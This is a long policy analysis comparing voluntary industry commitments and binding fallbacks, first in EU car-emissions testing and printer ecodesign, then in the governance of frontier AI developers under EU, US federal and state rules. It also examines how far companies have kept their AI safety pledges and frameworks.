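|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008, voluntary commitment | 170 to 154 | 182 to 178 |
| 2008–2015, binding law adopted in 2009 | 154 to 120 | 178 to 164 |
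| 2015–2017, no new target yet | 120 to 119 | 164 to 163 |

Only about a quarter of the official improvement under the voluntary commitment appeared on the road, compared with about 40 percent under the law. Road emissions fell by roughly 2 g a year between 2008 and 2015, compared with 0.6 g a year before, so the faster progress after the law was partly real. But the carmakers had missed their voluntary target by more than the official figures implied, and when they met the 2015 target of 130 g two years early, their cars still emitted about 166 g on the road.

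Earlier reports in the ICCT series found that changes in driving habits could not explain the growing gap. Much of it came from the way carmakers prepared for the test. The laboratory sets its rollers to imitate a car's air and rolling resistance, using settings the carmakers supplied. Independent testers measured higher resistance. One study that Tietge and colleagues cite attributes more than a third of the gap to the carmakers' settings, and another attributes more than half to tolerances in the laboratory procedure. The two estimates may overlap. Air conditioning and entertainment systems, which use energy on the road but stay off during the test, explain a smaller part.

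Carmakers that reported realistic figures were at a disadvantage, because their rivals could reach the same target more cheaply. As in the models of an AI race, a firm could fall behind by behaving well when others didn't.

### How carmakers met the binding standard

In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Reynaert (2020) used data on cars sold in seven European countries from 1998 to 2011 to separate real improvements in emissions from improvements on paper. He estimated how emissions depend on a car's weight, size and power, then counted any year-to-year fall in emissions among otherwise similar cars as technical progress.

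After the European Commission announced the binding standard in 2007, the average official emissions rating fell by 14 percent in four years. Carmakers didn't achieve this by selling smaller or less powerful cars. Measured by official ratings, technical progress sped up by about 2.4 percentage points a year. Reynaert repeated the calculation with road emissions, based on drivers' fuel purchases and odometer readings, and found that progress sped up by only about 0.7 points. He concludes that 30 percent of the extra progress was real and 70 percent was "gaming", his term for efforts that lower the official rating but not emissions on the road.

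Some of the gaming was crude. A carmaker could prepare one "golden vehicle" for the test, with taped-up gaps, special tyres and software that recognised the test. Reynaert counts as gaming any improvement in test results that doesn't appear on the road, so his measure also includes legitimate technology that works better in the laboratory. Tietge and colleagues give the example of systems that switch off the engine when the car stops. The road data cover only about a quarter of the car versions in Reynaert's main sample, so the 70 percent figure is less precise than it appears.

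Under the binding standard, a carmaker whose cars still emitted the 2007 average would have owed a penalty of about €1,280 per car, when the average car sold for €22,250. A large penalty gives a firm a strong reason to pass the test, but whether it passes by making cleaner cars depends on the cost and risk of gaming the test. Reynaert infers from the carmakers' choices that they expected gaming to cost less than the alternatives, even counting possible lawsuits and damage to their reputation.

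In Reynaert's simulation of the whole market, the law cut emissions by 5 percent, not the intended 18 percent. With strict enforcement and no gaming, the simulated cut is 12.6 percent. Consumers and carmakers would then have lost more money, because technology that really cuts emissions is expensive, but Reynaert finds that society as a whole would have gained. Under the law as enforced, the losses exceeded the value of the CO2 saved. The balance becomes slightly positive only when side benefits are included, such as fuel savings that buyers had undervalued and less congestion.

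### A better test and a new gap

From 2017 the EU phased in a more realistic laboratory test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that for cars first registered in 2018, road emissions exceeded the official figure by 30 percent under the old test and by about 8 percent under the new one. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have carried meters that record how much fuel they use. Data from about 8 million cars show road emissions 18 percent above the official figure for 2021 models and 19 percent above for 2023 models. These figures cover petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that don't plug in.

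The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a charged battery or fuel. Their road emissions were 265 percent above the official figure in 2021 and 401 percent above it in 2023, or about five times that figure. The official figure is based on an assumed share of distance driven on the battery, but the actual share is much lower.

Average official emissions from new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while their emissions on the road fell by 15 percent. The fall on the road came mostly from sales of electric cars. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16 percent and road emissions by only 1 percent. A better test reduced the bias in the official figures, but carmakers could still improve their results by selling more of the cars whose road emissions the test understated most.

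### The choices that decide a verdict

The baseline determines how much earlier progress an actor can count, as in Britain's energy agreements, and how much of the existing problem it can ignore. For example, the European Commission has to assess by 2026 a correction that would adjust carmakers' results from 2030 if the gap between their official and real-world emissions grows. Because the correction would apply only to growth, the gap that exists when it starts would remain uncorrected.

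The **indicator** determines which improvements count. The EU's 2015 standard adjusted each carmaker's target for the weight of its cars, allowing about 4.6 g more CO2 per km for every extra 100 kg. Germany, whose carmakers sold heavier cars, lobbied for a steep adjustment, while France and Italy wanted a flat target. Reynaert estimates that a flat target would have cut road emissions by 11 percent instead of 5, because carmakers would have changed their prices to sell more low-emission cars.

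Results depend on **coverage**, meaning which firms and products are counted. In Díaz and colleagues' data, the average gap across all makes is 18 percent without plug-in hybrids and 47 percent with them. Including them raises Volvo's gap from about 16 percent, which is better than average, to 163 percent, the worst among the large makes.

The source of the data can also change the result. For 2023 cars, the gap is 12 percent in data from the German fuel-tracking website and 19 percent in data from on-board meters. The website covers mostly private cars, while the meter data probably includes many company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel. But the meter data then covered only 13 percent of that year's new combustion cars and may have included too many expensive models. Carmakers collect much of the meter data themselves, although national governments have also collected some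 since 2023.

An auditor that a firm can hire and replace has a reason to be lenient, but public officials may have reasons too. Reynaert notes that enforcement of the car tests fell to national governments that were reluctant to be strict with their own carmakers. These governments didn't need the carmakers' fees, but they cared about jobs in an industry that accounts for about 6 percent of EU employment. The European Commission reports that national authorities must now also test cars already in use. This makes it less useful for a carmaker to submit a golden vehicle, a car specially prepared for the test, although some of the same governments still do the checking.

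### Printers and the EU's ecodesign rules

The EU's ecodesign law sets minimum environmental standards for products. Under a 2009 directive, an industry could propose a voluntary agreement for the European Commission to accept in place of regulation. According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the agreement had to represent the industry, set staged numerical objectives, involve civil society, and provide for monitoring and reporting, among other things.

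Makers of printers, copiers and scanners had such an agreement. A 2019 draft revision of their *Industry voluntary agreement to improve the environmental performance* reports that the signatories account for more than 80 percent of the units within its scope, a figure the inspector supplied from outside market data. But the agreement didn't cover cartridges, so high coverage of the listed products left out an important source of waste.

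According to the European Commission (2013), an independent inspector assessed each company and sent the results to the Commission. A company that withheld information risked losing its place in the agreement. A steering committee of the companies and the Commission managed the agreement and proposed future targets, while national governments and campaign groups attended only as observers. The companies therefore helped to decide the requirements that the independent inspector assessed them against.

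Checking compliance also costs money. The industry argued that its scheme was cheaper than regulation because its association spent less than €200,000 on behalf of 16 large manufacturers, or under €12,500 each. The European consumer groups ANEC and BEUC doubted this in their *Position paper on imaging equipment* (2014), warning that verification would add costs. A small budget may mean that the scheme is efficient, or that few printers are being tested.

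In March 2020 the Commission announced that it would regulate printers unless the industry reached an ambitious agreement within six months. In ECOS's *eNGO Comments on Imaging Equipment* (2020), campaigners quoted this deadline and cited an analysis of over a million printers in use. It found that more than 80 percent were less than three years old and only about 4 percent were at least five years old. This suggests that printers don't last long, though growing sales would also lower the average age. An agreement focused on energy use could meet its targets even if people kept throwing printers away after a few years.

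The industry proposed a revised agreement in April 2021, about seven months late. The Commission rejected it as not green enough, according to RTM World's *EU Commission Rejects Imaging Equipment Agreement*, and put printers in its 2022–2024 plan for new rules. The threat was credible in that the Commission did start work on regulation, but it moved slowly. In July 2024 it was still consulting on a draft. The Recycler's *EU draft law boosts printer reuse* reports that the rules would cover spare parts, repair and reuse, and would apply 18 months after entering into force. Even if the Commission had adopted them immediately, they would have started to apply in 2026, more than five years after the industry's deadline.

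The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1781* (2024) has since replaced the 2009 directive. It still has an article on "self-regulation measures", so the EU has kept the idea of industry agreements despite its experience with printers.

### Documents or results

A process measure records whether a firm did something that should reduce harm, such as publishing a plan, training staff or running a test. An outcome measure records whether the harm fell. The printer agreement included process measures such as making products easy to take apart and marking the plastics. An inspector can check both on a single printer, but neither shows that anyone recycled it. Giving an AI company credit for publishing a safety policy also relies on a process measure.

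Process measures work best when harm is rare or slow to appear. Suppose a careless firm has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a year and a careful firm has a 1 percent chance. If the regulator uses accidents as the trigger, q0 − q1 is only 0.01, and with L = 100 and p = 0.5 the threat supports spending of only 0.5. An inspection that fails 90 percent of careless firms and 5 percent of careful ones supports spending of 42.5. The inspector can also act before an accident. Firms control their own procedures, whereas results may depend on the weather, the economy or luck.

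However, 42.5 is the most a firm would spend on *passing the inspection*. If a convincing document costs 2 and the work it describes costs 30, the firm will produce the document and skip the work unless someone checks that the work was done. Even an honest firm may follow a procedure that doesn't reduce harm.

Outcome measures are harder to satisfy with paperwork, and they let firms find the cheapest way to reduce harm. They work well when the harm is frequent and easy to average. For example, fuel records from thousands of drivers can show that a car model's official figure is wrong, even though one driver's records are weak evidence. The measure still has to track the right outcome across the right products, and random variation may make it unsuitable as an automatic trigger for a single firm.

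The two kinds of measure can work together, as the management plans and the phosphorus target do in Florida's farm permits. For cars in Europe, the laboratory test could decide compliance while road data from on-board meters showed when the test needed correcting. This works only if policymakers are willing to correct it. The EU changed its formula for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and planned another change for 2027. According to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026), a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend further corrections.

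## Which AI rules have a real fallback

Neither the European Union nor the United States has an automatic fallback for frontier AI developers that miss a voluntary target. The EU has binding duties and a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they meet those duties. The American federal government has voluntary arrangements, and no law would take effect if they failed. A few American states have binding laws, which Congress could override.

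The table sets out the main arrangements as they stood in December 2026, using the same parts as Florida's phosphorus schemes.

| Arrangement | What it asks for | Who judges | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, drafting stage | An adequate code by 2 August 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office | No code, or an inadequate one | Common rules, if the Commission chose to write them |
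| EU duties, with the code as one way to show compliance | Documentation, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | The AI Office | A breach of the duties | Fines or limits on the model, if the Commission acts |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Early government access to the most capable models | The government decides which models count | None | Nothing specified |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Auditors that the companies choose | None | Nothing specified |
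| California's law | A published safety framework, incident reports | The state's attorney general | A breach of the law or of the developer's own framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has bound developers of new general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Most must document each model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for dangers, reduce any they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. By default, this class includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

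These duties are broad, and the Act doesn't specify, for example, how much testing is enough. A code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Three provisions connect it to the Act:

- Under Article 53(4), a developer may rely on the code to show that it meets the general duties, until official European standards are ready. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.
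- Article 55(2) sets up the same arrangement for the extra duties on systemic-risk models.
- Under Article 56(9), the Commission may write common rules itself if the experts had not finished a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.

A developer that refuses to sign the code therefore still has all the duties. Only the method of meeting them is voluntary, much as Florida's farms could choose how much rain to hold back under compulsory plans.

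Article 56(9) comes closer to a voluntary target with a mandatory fallback. The fallback was discretionary, because the Commission could have chosen not to write the rules, and a committee of member states would have had to vote on them. The experts published the code on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, one day before the deadline, the Commission and a board of member states confirmed that the code was adequate, so the fallback was never tested.

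The AI Office had organised the drafting, and if it had rejected the code, the Commission would have had to start again. The AI Office therefore had reasons to approve whatever the experts produced, though this doesn't show that the code is weak. The fallback may still be available, because the AI Office must keep checking whether the code achieves its aims, and the wording of Article 56(9) arguably allows common rules after a later finding that it doesn't.

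Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

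Signing has modest advantages. The Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, while other developers could expect more requests for information. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that thinks the code requires more than the Act does may still reasonably prefer to make its own case that it complies with the Act.

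For the first year the duties were binding, but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest possible fine is €1.5 billion. If skipping the required safety work raises the chance of that fine by 10 percentage points, the threat justifies spending up to €150 million on the work. If the chance rises by only one point, the figure is €15 million, which may not pay for much safety work at a company of that size.

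The Commission took more than five years to replace the printer makers' agreement with rules. It doesn't face that delay here, because the duties are already law. But it must still decide to open a case, and trade politics could affect that decision because the companies most likely to face one are American.

### Voluntary access to new models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a way for the US government to examine new models before release. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to qualify, with the help of a classified benchmark. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.

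Participation is voluntary, and the 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also fit the terms. Under Section 3(c), this part of the order can't be read as authority to require licensing or approval of new models. Congress could still pass such a requirement, but the president has disclaimed the obvious fallback in the same document that asks for cooperation.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the arrangement works either. Officials met the main developers in August to discuss the framework and had no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

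Some lawyers think developers have less choice than the order implies. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* argues that taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. It also notes that an earlier plan had a 90-day review. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says export controls worked as a market ban on some of Anthropic's models.

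So the threat behind the order may be real even though the text contains none. But it is a poor substitute for a mandatory fallback, because a developer doesn't know what would displease the government or whether full cooperation would prevent that. The Colorado River states faced a similarly vague threat in 2022, and they let the deadline pass.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control in it:

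- Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and how they behave, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks them again.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

The president called the accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, a claim nobody can prove false. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards. The committee's agreements with companies, by contrast, must by law be effective,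 verifiable and enforceable.

The companies committed to slightly more than this. In a later sentence of the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that fails to do it.

The closest the accord comes to a threat is a remark that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Unlike the Swiss CO2 Act, it includes no levy, maximum rate or earliest date, and it doesn't make legislation depend on companies failing to keep their promises. Congress might write the controls into law because companies had ignored them, or because they had worked so well that everyone should have them, so a company that wants to avoid a law can't tell from the text whether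 keeping its promise would help.

Companies also largely decide who measures their compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method. Cato regards this freedom as a strength, since government licensing could slow auditors down and make the rules too rigid. But the same freedom lets a company pick a lenient auditor, and two companies' clean reports may rest on very different tests.

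The accord also doesn't cover every major AI company. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not sign either. Cato adds that a new developer could develop frontier AI without having joined.

### The dates set in December

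On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on some dates, which the accord had lacked. Reuters reported the White House's account:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls that monitor their models' behaviour |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
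| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Under the second item, the companies owe only "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by the end of December, according to a longer quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The reported statement sets no date for the controls themselves.

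All four milestones are process measures, which a company can meet without making any model safer. But they are easy to check, unlike a promise of "robust" controls. By February it should be possible to tell which companies have an auditor, provided they disclose it.

Neither account of the White House statement mentions a consequence for missing a deadline or says who would declare that a company had missed one. The accord now has a target and deadlines, but still no trigger or fallback.

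### Whether the FTC could enforce the promises

Consumer law may already provide a partial fallback, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained an earlier set of voluntary pledges from AI companies. Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't* argued at the time that the FTC could enforce them. The agency had brought numerous cases against businesses that falsely claimed to follow voluntary data-protection schemes between Europe and the United States. American states have almost identical powers.

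Cato makes the same argument about the new accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account.

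The main legal difficulty is that the FTC must show a statement was false or misleading. Cato asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect it from a lawsuit. The FTC would also need to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and it is not obvious that someone who pays for a chatbot relied on a promise about how the company monitors training. For a first offence, the agency usually obtains an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks it.

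Ferguson may not want to bring such a case either. In August he described the agency's AI work as catching products that fall short of their marketing (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). In September he said the president would set federal AI policy (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*), and this president favours self-policing. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, asked Congress to help regulate AI and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

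The December milestones make it somewhat easier for the FTC to bring a case. If a company announces that it has hired an outside auditor when it hasn't, the FTC can point to a plainly false statement. It could do much less about a company that openly decided not to hire one, because deception law punishes false claims rather than low standards. FTC enforcement may therefore encourage companies to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

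### Whether Congress would act

A federal law is the most obvious candidate for a fallback, and the November 2026 elections made one more likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Democrats take control in January. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

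The FRONTIER Act is one of the broadest bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it would require developers to report incidents, assess safety continually and undergo independent audits. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been reworking it, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

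The American AI Security Act is narrower. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

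This would turn the voluntary access in the June order into a duty. Unusually, though, if the government doesn't finish its review on time, the developer may release the model anyway. The deadline protects companies from an agency that stalls, but if there are too few reviewers or too many new models at once, a dangerous model could be released before the government finishes reviewing it.

In September, Republican and Democratic negotiators in the Senate were working on a third approach, which would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe releases. Companies could challenge those blocks in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed this from Reuters, which relied on aides and others close to the talks. No text was public, and the negotiators disagreed over who should run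 the safety tests.

The president can veto any of these proposals, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Before a bill reaches him, it usually also needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, which would take at least four Republicans.

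That is difficult but possible. Some Republicans support new rules, and in an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Lawmakers could attach a safety rule to a bill that the president wants to sign. In November, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill in this way. But AP found no clear agreement on which ideas should go into a final law.

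Even a likely law may give companies little reason to keep the accord, because their incentive depends on how much a breach would raise the chance of the law passing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would cost a company 100, and that Congress passes it with a probability of 40 percent if companies break the accord and 30 percent if they keep it. Keeping the accord then lowers the company's expected cost from 40 to 30, a saving of 10. If Congress would pass the law either way, keeping the accord saves nothing. As Crowell & Moring and MeriTalk describe the two bills, neither makes its duties depend on whether companies have kept their promises.

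A flagrant breach or another serious incident could still change votes. The European carmakers faced that kind of political reaction, and it took years to produce a law. Some developers might also welcome a rule that binds their rivals, as the models of AI races suggest, in which case the prospect of a law would hardly threaten them. Ferguson warned that companies asking for regulation together with an exemption from competition law may instead want barriers that keep out new competitors.

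### What the states add

State laws already bind developers, whatever happens to the accord. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes three that take effect one after another.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

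This lets California enforce promises that developers write for themselves. The FTC would have to show that a broken promise had deceived someone, whereas in California the breach itself is enough. But the law sets no minimum level of safety. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives its reasons, so the law does more to stop a company from quietly ignoring its own rules than to stop it from writing lax ones. The maximum fine for one violation is also small, less than a thousandth of the €1.5 billion that the invented company could owe under the EU's Act, so bad publicity may worry a developer more.

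New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on with legislators in December 2025 gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows, and permits fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of compliance from 2028, which California does not require. An outside auditor is more likely than an official reading the published framework to discover that a company hasn't put its internal controls into practice.

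These state laws are mandates, not fallbacks, but they may put pressure on Congress. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that state laws are one reason she has become more optimistic about a federal law. Companies that dislike following several sets of rules have a reason to accept a single national law. More states may soon pass similar laws, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

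### How federal law could remove them

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on a subject it regulates. The effect depends on which state laws it overrides. Suppose a federal law required an independent audit every two years. Illinois could keep its yearly audit if the federal law overrode only weaker state laws, but if it overrode all state laws on the subject, developers would be audited half as often as Illinois now plans to require.

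The Senate draft that Stan described in September would override state AI laws. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only those less strict than the federal rules. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed on how to treat state laws.

The president has tried to weaken state laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge some of them in court and to attach conditions to certain federal funds. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on judges and on how much the states need the money. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. That law doesn't concern catastrophic risks, but a ruling against it could encourage challenges to laws that do.

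Congress could also trade pre-emption for strict federal duties, because developers would gain a good deal from having one federal law replace several state laws. Legislators lose that bargaining power if they override the states first and leave the federal duties for later. In the meantime, American developers would face the accord, the June order and whatever the FTC could do about broken promises.

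## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

AI developers made most of their safety promises without a mandatory fallback, so their record gives some idea of what companies will do for other reasons, such as reputation, competition or conviction. But most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

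- attack their own models to find dangers, with outside help (known as red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- make AI-generated sound and images identifiable;
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
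- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes these commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. But the administration said it would seek new laws in any case, so a company could not avoid regulation by keeping its commitments. Nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept them.

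Where a commitment in the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that stayed behind the leaders might never release a covered model. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

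The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Reward reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
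| Share information | 53% | All joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government |
| Study risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Publish reports | 64% | All reported what their models can do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Identify AI-generated content | 92% | Companies that make no sound or images got full marks |

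The paper gives two different averages for protecting model weights, apparently because it counts Palantir as 0 percent in one and 100 percent in the other. High scores on the four indicators for identifying AI-generated content raise the overall average, which falls to about 47 percent without them.

Companies did best where a commitment matched their commercial interests. Describing what a model can do helps to sell it, but publishing a safety evaluation may not. The July 2023 signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the September signatories scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The same kind of self-selection makes voluntary pollution programmes hard to judge.

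### What public evidence leaves out

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason to keep some security details secret, although for each security indicator at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

Wang and colleagues awarded some points generously, giving credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, because the White House had never said how much was enough. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. Companies could be even more generous when assessing themselves. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws as proof of compliance,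 but didn't specify that they covered its AI systems.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it doesn't compare the signatories' conduct with their earlier conduct or with that of companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that, after six months, signatories publish a report on what they did for each commitment, which would at least make such a comparison easier.

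### Scoring the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assess the twelve published frameworks and name six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that promised a framework but didn't publish one. These failures are clearer than most in the White House study, because anyone can check whether a document exists.

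Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risks, and assigns responsibility for them. The median framework scored 18 percent.

Eight companies appear in both studies:

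| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The order is similar, but the framework scores are far lower because the standard is much harder to meet. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They disclose that SaferAI helped with the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

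A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would score 54 percent. A company could publish such a framework by copying its competitors' wording, without changing its practices. The scores measure what companies have written down, and their conduct may be better or worse. A company with careful internal practices but a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share them.

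The scores also reflect whether a framework includes a process, not how good that process is. A company can earn credit for a danger threshold that is too high, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. xAI's draft set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and its new framework lets the company consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes. The changes may reflect lessons learned or lower standards, and outsiders can't tell which.

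### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 had its own trigger and fallback. If a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help produce biological weapons, the policy required stricter safeguards. If the company couldn't provide them in time, it would pause development and deployment. But Anthropic set the thresholds, ran the tests and would have had to impose the pause on itself.

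In February 2026 it dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, so it could not make a convincing case to other companies or governments.
- The federal government had done little about AI safety and had turned its attention to competitiveness.
- The safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

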